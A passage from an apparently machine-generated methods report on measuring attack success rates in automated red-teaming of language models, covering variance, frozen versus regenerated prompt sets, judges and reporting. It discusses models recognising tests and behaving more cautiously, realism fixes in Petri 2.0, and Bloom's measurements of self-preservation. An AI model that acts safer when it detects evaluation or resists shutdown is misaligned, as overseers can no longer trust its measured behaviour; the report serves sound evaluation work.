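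*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested fixed seeds on thousands of completions from OpenAI's interface and found that the outputs mostly matched, with occasional differences at a small number of positions. It also notes that the same open-weight model can perform differently across providers, because they may format the input differently or store the weights at lower precision. An open-weight model's name is therefore not enough to identify a generator that a provider hosts.

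Testers who run an open-weight generator themselves can get exact repeats. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for running such models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the original fix slowed the model by about 61.5% and that the SGLang version reduced this overhead to about 34%. Thinking Machines Lab warns that a change in hardware or software version can also change the results, so both have to stay the same. Storing the prompts is much easier, since a set of 600 prompts with 100 tokens each takes up only a few hundred kilobytes.

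These small differences seem to affect exact wording more than failure rates. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) tested whether a target's refusals depend on which other requests are in the same batch. It found no overall effect, although the experiment could only have detected an effect of about 4.7 percentage points or more. The few replies that changed tended to become less safe. Freezing the prompt set does not prevent these changes, because it fixes only the prompts.

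#### Retired models

Researchers cannot exactly repeat a generation run once the provider has withdrawn the generator. Bloom's main results used Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic retired less than eight months after Bloom's release. The dates in the table come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, except the GPT-3.5 Turbo date, which comes from OpenAI's developer documentation.

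| Model | What it generated | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Bloom's scenarios and conversations | August 5, 2026 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | ASTRAL's prompts | October 23, 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Half of Petri 2.0's conversations | November 30, 2026 |
| GPT-5 | Political questions in a Bloom experiment | December 11, 2026 |
| GPT-4o | The persona prompts of Deng and colleagues | January 14, 2027 |
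| GPT-5.1 | The other half of Petri 2.0's conversations | April 1, 2027 |

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI gives at least six months for most models but as little as two weeks for previews. Some access may continue after a model's retirement date. Amazon and Google set their own schedules for the Claude models they host, and OpenAI sometimes lets developers pay for dedicated capacity. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparative studies. It has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to make old models available again, but has not said when.

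Judge models get retired too. Claude Opus 4.5, one of Petri 2.0's three judges, will shut down on January 22, 2027. After that, nobody can score a new target with the same panel through Anthropic's interface, even if the prompts are still available.

### What to archive

The archive has to be complete enough for someone else to reuse the prompts, repeat the procedure and recalculate the results.

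| What to store | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Every final prompt, word for word, with its topic label and any system prompt | Testing another target on the same set |
| Every rejected output and the reason for rejecting it | Checking how filtering and selection changed the ASR |
| The generator's instruction, examples, quotas, filters and any web pages it read | Generating a new set in the same way |
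| The generator's exact version, provider, date, requested settings and reasoning effort | Finding out why a new set differs |
| For an open-weight generator, its weights, software, hardware, numerical precision and random seed | Repeating the run exactly |
| Every reply and verdict, with the judge's version and instructions | Applying another counting rule or another judge |

The log should include the requested settings and whether the generator used them, since some interfaces ignore the temperature setting without returning an error. For multi-turn tests, the archive should contain the full transcripts, including any tool results that the generator made up.

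Summary figures are rarely enough to correct a flawed comparison afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues note that testers often need very detailed logs to do this, and had to run their own experiments because the logs available to them were insufficient.

The archive should not depend on the provider's storage. OpenAI set November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for its reusable stored prompts and for Evals, its service for running tests.

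It also helps to publish a checksum, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if any character in the file does. A tester who keeps the prompts private can still use the checksum to show later that two results came from the same file.

### Frozen or regenerated sets

A frozen set is the best choice for comparing targets at one point in time. Every target gets the same prompts, so a difference in ASR cannot come from one target having received an easier set. The tester can also see which prompts one target handled safely and another did not. The drawback is that every comparison depends on a single random sample of prompts, and a different sample might have given different results.

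Frozen sets also lose value as their prompts leak into training data and as models improve. Regenerating the set helps with both problems. Gupta and colleagues built Bloom around its configuration file for this reason, so that researchers can produce harder and more realistic tests as models improve.

A new set can still support a valid comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of testing a system for toxic speech in Canada, where the English and French tests must use different prompts. The results are comparable if both tests use the same definition of toxic speech and each suits its language. Similarly, two generated sets need the same definition of failure and similar difficulty. The construction procedure can keep the definition constant, but someone has to check the difficulty.

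The tester makes that check by running a fixed group of reference models on every set. The tester can also use them to detect whether a frozen set has leaked into training. In this invented example, the reference models are older than the frozen set, so they cannot have trained on it.

| | Frozen set | New set |
|---|---|---|
| Reference models | 20% | 22% |
| New target | 6% | 19% |

The reference models score about the same on both sets. The new target beats them by 14 points on the frozen set but by only 3 on the new one. With 600 prompts in each set, that 11-point difference is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The target was probably trained on the frozen prompts or on very similar ones. Open-weight models make the best reference models because no provider can retire them.

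#### Whether to publish the prompts

Publishing the prompts lets others check their validity, which is how the problems with the political set came to light. But it also speeds up leakage and gives anyone who wants to misuse a model a set of prompts already selected because they work. The risk depends on the subject. It is low for questions with false premises or requests for feedback on a poem, and higher for working requests for dangerous instructions.

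For sensitive topics, testers can publish the definition, the results by topic, a checksum and a few harmless examples, and give the full set only to researchers they trust. Withholding the prompts offers less protection if testers publish the complete construction procedure, because anyone with a similar generator can produce new ones.

For repeated testing, a reasonable approach is to generate a new prompt set for each round, freeze it, run it on every target in that round and keep it private until the round ends. Running the same reference models on each new set provides a basis for comparing results across rounds.

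#### Freezing a Bloom test

Gupta and colleagues explain how to set up Bloom's static mode, which reuses the same messages in single-exchange tests. The tester instructs the model that invents the scenarios to specify the exact system prompt and user message, and the model that runs the conversation to copy them word for word. Bloom's repository includes a file of instructions for this. Since a language model does the copying, the tester should compare the messages sent with the stored ones.

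For longer conversations, the tester can store the scenario and the opening message, but the rest of the conversation will depend on the target's replies. A fixed script would keep the user's messages identical across runs, but some might not make sense after an unexpected reply. Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom for tests that need precise control, such as changing a single word between two prompts.

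### Targets that recognise the test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave more cautiously than it would in actual use, so its measured failure rate would be too low. Implausible users, inconsistent tool results or an overly convenient opportunity for bad behaviour can make a generated test recognisable.

In Bloom's main experiments on 16 models, Gupta and colleagues had the judge record whether the target indicated, without prompting, that it was in a test. Only Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 did so repeatedly. Gupta and colleagues warn that models could recognize Bloom's tests more often if the tests end up in training data, but they have not measured this. Regenerating the prompts might not help much, since a model could learn the general style of the tests as well as their exact wording.

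Testers can discard the transcripts in which the target recognised the test. When Gupta and colleagues measured self-preference in Claude Sonnet 4.5, they started with 150 transcripts and removed those with high scores for recognition, lack of realism or invalidity, and the measured rate rose slightly. This filtering can distort a comparison between targets, because each recognises different tests and so ends up with a different set. It is safer to remove unrealistic prompts before any target sees them, or to drop a prompt for every target if one of them recognised it. The second option still favours prompts that suit the most perceptive model, so the tester should also report the unfiltered results.

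#### Petri 2.0's realism measures

Anthropic tried to make the tests more convincing in Petri 2.0. It distinguishes between signs of a test that a scenario needs and those it could do without. A test of whether a model misuses its authority has to give the model unusual authority, even if that looks suspicious, but it can avoid an implausible user or an obviously planted temptation.

Anthropic made two changes to remove the avoidable clues. It added a classifier model that checks each message from the model running the test and sends it back for a rewrite if it seems unrealistic. It also rewrote the scenario instructions by hand, adding concrete names, places and background so that the model running the test had less to invent. The table shows the median relative reduction in recognition for Claude models.

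| Change | Reduction in recognition |
|---|---|
| Rewritten scenarios only | 21.7% |
| Realism classifier only | 37.2% |
| Both | 47.3% |

If the two changes worked independently, the combined reduction would be 1 − (0.783 × 0.628), or about 51%, so they seem to address mostly different clues. These are relative reductions, so a model that recognised 30% of the tests would still recognise about 16% after both changes.

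The figures also cover only cases where the model said it was being tested. Anthropic expects the changes to also reduce unspoken recognition but has no concrete evidence of how much. For most targets, the rates of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar, which could mean that recognition had little effect on behaviour or that much of the recognition remained.

Several models became less likely to take drastic action on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic concluded that this was probably because the rewritten scenarios introduced the opportunity later and buried it in routine material, so some models never noticed it. Someone who looked only at the scores could mistake this for safer behaviour. A tester can have the judge record whether the target noticed the opportunity, and report the models that declined it separately from those that missed it.

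## Estimating the spread and comparing two results

If a tester runs the same construction procedure twice on the same target, the two attack success rates (ASRs) will differ by chance. The tester needs to know how large these differences usually are to interpret a gap between two targets' ASRs.

### The variance formula

Suppose a tester makes G prompt sets of n prompts each, collects r replies to every prompt, and averages all the verdicts. The variance of the resulting ASR is

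S/G + P/(Gn) + R/(Gnr).

S is the variance between sets, P the variance between prompts within a set, and R the variance between replies to the same prompt, including any randomness in the judge. The square root of the total is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured ASR and the procedure's long-run average.

The following example uses S = 0.0016, P = 0.06 and R = 0.10, values that fit a target that fails about 20% of the time. Each set contains 100 prompts unless the table gives another number.

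| Design | Replies in total | Set term | Prompt term | Reply term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set, one reply per prompt | 100 | 0.0016 | 0.0006 | 0.0010 | 0.057 |
| One set, ten replies per prompt | 1,000 | 0.0016 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 | 0.048 |
| One set of 1,000 prompts, one reply each | 1,000 | 0.0016 | 0.00006 | 0.0001 | 0.042 |
| Three sets, one reply per prompt | 300 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 | 0.033 |
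| Ten sets, one reply per prompt | 1,000 | 0.00016 | 0.00006 | 0.0001 | 0.018 |

Collecting ten replies per prompt instead of one takes ten times as many replies and lowers the standard error only from 5.7 to 4.8 percentage points. The extra replies shrink only the reply term, because they all answer the same 100 prompts. If that set happens to be unusually hard, more replies won't correct for it. Using three sets with one reply per prompt takes fewer replies and lowers the standard error to 3.3 points, because G, the number of sets, divides all three terms.

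S is above zero only if the prompts in a set share something that changes from run to run. In Bloom, for example, one model writes a description of the behaviour and every scenario in the set builds on it. Prompts based on the same day's web search also share a source. If the generator writes every prompt in a separate call, with the same instruction and nothing else in common, S is zero and one set of 300 prompts is as good as three sets of 100.

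### Choosing the error bar for the claim

The terms that belong in the standard error depend on what the tester wants to claim. The next table uses one set of 100 prompts and the same three variances.

| What the claim covers | Variances that count | One reply per prompt | Ten replies per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| These 100 prompts | R | 3.2 points | 1.0 point |
| All prompts this run could have produced | P and R | 4.0 points | 2.6 points |
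| All sets the procedure could produce | S, P and R | 5.7 points | 4.8 points |

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* makes a similar distinction for ordinary benchmarks, between accuracy on a fixed list of questions and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy on the population needs a wider interval, so two models can differ significantly on the list without differing significantly on the population. For a frozen set of prompts, the narrower interval is correct as long as the tester makes claims only about those prompts.

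Testers' most common mistake is using the middle row for a claim that needs the bottom row. With 100 prompts, a 95% interval based on P and R alone extends 7.8 points either side of the ASR and contains the procedure's long-run average 83% of the time. With 1,000 prompts, it extends 2.5 points either side and contains that average about 45% of the time, because adding prompts narrows the interval without reducing the variance between sets.

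*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports this effect in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. A model judged the same pairs, and the simple 95% intervals ignored variation from the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. These intervals performed reasonably with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the true value only 78% of the time.

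The usual formula for choosing a sample size also ignores variation between sets. Freenor and colleagues generated 384 prompts because that number gives a margin of error of at most five points with 95% confidence, which is correct if the prompts are independent. But if sets varied as much as in the example, the margin for the whole procedure would be at least 7.8 points with one set, however many prompts it contained.

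### Estimating the three variances

A tester can estimate all three variances from a pilot with at least two sets and at least two replies per prompt:

1. For R, calculate the variance among the replies to each prompt and average it over the prompts.
2. For P, calculate the variance of the prompts' failure rates within each set, average it over the sets, and subtract R/r.
3. For S, calculate the variance of the sets' ASRs and subtract (P + R/r)/n.

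The subtractions matter because noise at one level also increases the variance measured at the level above. With five replies per prompt, the failure rates in the example would have a variance of 0.08, a third more than the true P of 0.06. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* warns of the same inflation when researchers compare judges using only a few repeated calls.

Suppose three sets of 100 prompts, with one reply each, give ASRs of 15%, 20% and 25%. Their variance is 0.0025. Sampling 100 prompts accounts for about 0.0016, leaving 0.0009 for S, which is a standard deviation of three percentage points between sets. If the ASRs had been 18%, 20% and 22%, their variance would have been 0.0004 and the estimate of S would have been negative. *CyclicJudge* (2026), which split the variance of model-judged scores into similar parts, sets negative estimates to zero, as is standard. Such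 a zero means the variance was too small to detect, and the paper cautions against reading it as no variance at all.

Three sets are enough to detect a large S but not to measure it precisely. If the sets' ASRs are normally distributed, as is usually assumed, their true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate from three sets. With ten sets, the range is 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

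A tester who only needs an error bar can skip the separate estimates and treat each set's ASR as one observation. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the ASRs divided by √G. With three sets, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the mean instead of the usual two, because three sets give a poor estimate of the spread. For ASRs of 15%, 20% and 25%, the interval runs from 8% to 32%. With ten sets and the same standard deviation, it would extend about 3.6 points either side.

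#### Judges and generators add their own terms

How much variance the judge adds depends on whether the tester reruns the same judge or chooses a new one. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used a fixed panel of three judge models to score replies from three AI systems. Collecting new replies added 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as having the panel rescore stored replies, so the paper recommends collecting more replies rather than rescoring the same ones.

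Messing instead varied the judge model, having three judges score each of 141 prompt-and-reply pairs from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges, including their disagreements over particular replies and their sensitivity to the wording of their instructions, accounted for 73% of the variance. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many verdicts. Adding two more wordings and repeating each verdict eight times would cut it by only another 5% and require 120 times as many verdicts as the original setup. Rerunning one judge many times therefore doesn't show how much the ASR depends on that judge.

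The generator creates the same problem one level up. Averaging more sets from one generator only brings the ASR closer to that generator's own average, so it cannot remove the generator's bias. With H generators, G sets from each and a variance B between generators, the variance becomes

B/H + S/(HG) + P/(HGn) + R/(HGnr).

Suppose generators' averages have a standard deviation of five points, so B is 0.0025. If three sets from one generator are used to estimate the average over all such generators, the standard error is 6.0 points, although the earlier formula gives 3.3. Using one set from each of three generators takes about the same resources and reduces the standard error to 4.4 points. With a single generator, the standard error cannot fall below five points.

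### How repeatable Bloom's results are

Bloom offers some of the most direct evidence on how much results vary between regenerated sets. Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours, generating three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, 19,200 conversations in all. They describe the variation between sets as generally low, and most error bars in their main results are short.

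Those bars show the standard deviation across three sets, which is 1.7 times the standard error of their average. If a model shows the behaviour in 20% of conversations, random sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of about four percentage points between sets of 100. Short bars therefore suggest that Bloom's S is small, but three sets per model are too few to establish that for any one model.

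In a separate experiment, Gupta and colleagues repeated tests of three behaviours five times each. Results for self-preservation, the tendency to resist shutdown or replacement, varied most. They attribute this to longer conversations and to inconsistent scoring by GPT-5, the judge. The three tests also used different target models and different models to run the tests, so the experiment does not show that self-preservation is inherently harder to measure.

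They also generated ten scenarios with five variants of each. Scores varied most where the behaviour appeared only some of the time, as they did with exact repeats of a scenario.

#### What Kendall's W measures

The first section gave Kendall's W for the order of four Claude models on self-preference under different configurations. W is 1 if every ranking is the same and 0 if the models all have the same average rank. To calculate it, add up each model's ranks, find how far each total is from the average total, square these distances and add them to get D. With m rankings of k models,

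W = 12D / [m²(k³ − k)].

Suppose four rankings of four models give rank totals of 7, 8, 9 and 16. The average total is 10, so D is 9 + 4 + 1 + 36 = 50, and W is 0.63.

The average W for m random rankings is 1/m, so a value of 0.38 is less impressive with four rankings than with 20. The table compares Bloom's results with this baseline. Its fifth column converts W into the average rank correlation between pairs of rankings, (mW − 1)/(m − 1).

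| What changed | Settings compared | W | Average W for random rankings | Average correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the instructions | 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| Maximum conversation length | 1, 2, 5 or 10 turns | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Reasoning effort of the model running the test | Four levels | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.21 |

Gupta and colleagues' W values of 0.66 and 0.63 are good evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was usually the least biased of the four models, but almost no evidence of a stable order among the other three. Gupta and colleagues call the rankings mostly robust to changes in examples and conversation length, but one model with a stable rank can produce most of this agreement. If one of four models comes last every time and the other three are in random order, W averages 0.68 with five rankings and 0.70 with four, slightly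 above the reported values.

The result for reasoning effort is weaker still. If one model had been the least biased at all four effort levels, W would have been at least 0.6. W was only 0.38, so Sonnet 4.5 cannot have been the least biased at every level, although the post describes it that way.

Sampling noise alone can swap the ranks of models with similar rates, so some of the reshuffling may not come from the settings. To separate the two effects, a tester could also calculate W for several sets made with the same settings and see how much lower it is when a setting changes.

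Bloom ranked the four Claude models for self-preference in the same order as an earlier Anthropic test when Gupta and colleagues gave it four examples modelled on that test. Two random orders of four models would match one time in 24. Because the examples copied the earlier test's format, the match shows that Bloom can reproduce a known test, but it is weaker evidence that Bloom would agree with a differently designed one.

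### Comparing two targets

A paired analysis compares two targets prompt by prompt on the same frozen set. It usually estimates the difference between them more precisely than testing each target on a separate set.

In this invented example, targets A and B each give one reply to the same 600 prompts.

| | B fails | B replies acceptably | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 110 | 60 | 170 |
| A replies acceptably | 30 | 400 | 430 |
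| Total | 140 | 460 | 600 |

A fails on 28.3% of the prompts and B on 23.3%, a gap of five points. The gap comes entirely from the 90 prompts on which only one of them fails. If b is the number on which only A fails, c the number on which only B fails and n the number of prompts, the standard error of the gap is

√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n.

The standard error of the gap here is 1.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from 1.9 to 8.1 points. If the targets had answered two separate sets of 600 independent prompts with the same ASRs, the standard error would be 2.5 points and the interval would run from 0.1 to 9.9 points. If those sets also varied with an S of 0.0016, the standard error would be 6.2 points, which is larger than the gap.

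Two targets can differ significantly even when their separate confidence intervals overlap. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department, sensibly recommends confidence intervals for almost every evaluation, but adds that when the intervals for two models overlap, there may be no statistical reason to prefer one of them. In the example, the separate intervals overlap (24.7% to 31.9% for A and 19.9% to 26.7% for B), but the gap in the paired analysis is more than three standard errors.

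Pairing helps most when the same prompts are hard for every target. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) gives an idea of how much prompt difficulty is shared across models, though it scored the usefulness of replies rather than their safety. Differences between prompts that affected all models alike made up 44% of the variance. Another 24% came from particular models doing better or worse on particular prompts, 25% from differences between repeated replies to the same prompt, and only 7.4% from the models' average quality. By these figures, pairing would remove the 44% and nearly halve the variance of a comparison between two models, about the same reduction as using 1.9 times as many prompts.

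Extra replies did little for a single ASR, but they are much more useful once the tester has paired the results. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates how large the gap between two models must be to be statistically significant on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With unpaired results and one answer per problem, the gap must be about 11 points. Pairing alone or averaging many answers alone reduces it to about eight, and doing both reduces it to between two and four. Wang's data come only from tests with right and wrong answers, so the gain for safety prompts could differ.

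#### From one frozen set to other sets

A paired result can still depend on the prompt set, because the prompts may happen to suit one target. To check, the tester can repeat the comparison on newly generated sets and treat the gap on each set as one observation. If A's ASR is 5, 2 and 6 points higher than B's on three sets, the average gap is 4.3 points and the standard error is 1.2. With only three observations, the 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 9.5 points, so the tester cannot rule out that A and B are equally safe under this procedure. Six sets with the same average and spread would give an interval of 2.1 to 6.5 points.

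Bloom generated new sets for each of the 16 models, so its main results are not paired. With the variances from the first example, the gap between two models with three sets of 100 each would have a standard error of 4.6 points, so gaps below about nine points could easily be due to chance. Sixteen models form 120 pairs, and about six of those pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level even if all the models were equally safe. Testers should therefore decide in advance which comparisons matter, or use a stricter threshold.

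A paired analysis does not protect against errors that affect the two targets differently, such as those from a judge that misclassifies one target's refusals or a frozen prompt set that one of the targets generated.

### Comparing two dates or two generators

A developer who tests a new model version with a new prompt set has changed two things at once. If the old version is still available, the best solution is to run both versions on the new set for an ordinary paired comparison. If the provider has retired the old version, the developer needs to link the two sets, for example by running a group of reference models on both.

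Suppose the old version had an ASR of 24% in March and the new one has 18% on a new set in September.

| | March set | September set | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 24% (old version) | 18% (new version) | −6 points |
| Average of five reference models | 30% | 22% | −8 points |

The reference models have not changed, so the drop in their ASR means that the September set is easier. The easier set accounts for more than the whole improvement, and after adjusting for it, the new version is two points worse than the old one.

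The uncertainty in this result depends on how much the reference models' changes vary. If the changes were −11, −9, −8, −7 and −5 points, their standard deviation would be 2.2 points. An unchanged sixth model would probably have shown a similar change, give or take about 2.4 points. With only five reference models, the 95% interval for the adjusted change extends almost seven points either side of +2, so the tester has no good evidence that the model became either safer or less safe. If the reference models' changes had ranged from −20 to +2, the link would have been too weak to use.

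The adjustment assumes that the new set is easier or harder for the tested model by about as much as for the reference models. This assumption can fail badly, as in the web-search experiment by Ugarte and colleagues, where failures on Llama 2 more than doubled while the total over all targets barely changed. Someone who used the other models as references would have wrongly concluded that Llama 2 itself had become less safe. Using several reference models from different developers, with ASRs close to the tested model's, makes this mistake less likely. Wang warns that a single reference model cannot capture what is particular to a pair of models.

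The same method works for two generators, but subtracting percentage points can produce impossible results at low rates. Suppose one team measures a 20% failure rate for target X, and another team, using a different generator, measures 28% for target Y. Reference models average 25% on the first team's set and 35% on the second's. The odds of failure are the failure rate divided by the rate of acceptable replies. For the reference models they are 0.333 and 0.538, so the second set multiplies the odds by 1.6. Dividing Y's odds by the same factor gives an estimated failure rate of 19% on the first team's set, so X and Y look equally safe. If Y's rate had been 6%, subtracting the ten-point difference would have given −4%, while using odds would have given 3.8%.

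### Deciding what to report

Monteuuis and colleagues argue that a paper can omit some settings if it only ranks attack methods. They repeated each attack from five random seeds. Most ASRs varied by up to 20 points between seeds, and one varied by 50, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same. They conclude that a paper can omit the seed unless it reports an absolute ASR, which should be averaged over at least three seeds. They say every paper should report at least the judge's temperature, and the number of consecutive "harmful" verdicts required for a success both during the search for a prompt and in the final scoring. For one attack method, they add the judge's temperature during the search.

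*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' answers, uses measurement theory to separate errors that change the order of the results from errors that change their level. A prompt set that raises every target's ASR by the same amount doesn't change their ranking. Suppose the targets' true ASRs have a variance of 0.0025, the common effect of the prompt set has a variance of 0.0016, and other errors have a variance of 0.0005. The reliability of the ranking is then 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.0005) = 0.83, while that of the absolute rates is 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.0016 + 0.0005) = 0.54.

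A tester can't know in advance which settings leave the ranking unchanged. Monteuuis and colleagues found out by varying the settings, using small prompt sets and five open-weight targets. Their result covers rankings of attack methods, whereas Bloom's rankings of targets were far from stable when the reasoning effort changed. Readers may also want the absolute rate for a purpose the tester didn't anticipate. Recording a setting takes very little effort, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that missing details often make a flawed comparison impossible to correct later.

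The archive can hold every setting, while the main text of the report can give only those a reader needs to interpret the result. Testers easily forget to record the changes they make to the test along the way. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends documenting each revision, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The document excludes red teaming from its scope, but this advice applies equally well to generated prompts.

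| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Definition of failure, replies per prompt and counting rule | Single-try and any-of-K rates measure different things |
| Generator, version, date, instruction and settings | They determine which prompts the ASR describes |
| Number of sets, prompts per set and topic shares | They show which variances the average has reduced |
| Prompts refused, rejected or lost, by topic | Missing prompts change the mix |
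| Target's version, settings and system prompt | The result applies only to that configuration |
| Judge's version and instructions, and its error rates for each target | Uneven errors can look like a difference in safety |
| Confidence interval and what it covers | An interval for one frozen set is too narrow for the whole procedure |
| ASR for each set and each generator | Readers can estimate the spread themselves |
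| Results for each prompt, at least in the archive | Others can make paired comparisons |
| Reference models' ASRs on the same sets | Later testers can link their results to these |
| All sets and configurations tried, including discarded ones | Reporting only the best result biases the ASR |
| Tester's relationship to the developer | Readers can judge possible conflicts of interest |

Discarded runs deserve particular attention because testers can easily regenerate a test and try again. Messing calculates how much a developer gains by submitting several variants and publishing only the best score, and the same reasoning applies to prompt sets. With the standard error of 5.7 points from the first example, a tester who generated five sets and reported only the lowest ASR would on average report 13% for a target that fails 20% of the time. Each of the five sets could be valid, so a reader could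 detect the problem only by knowing the number of attempts.
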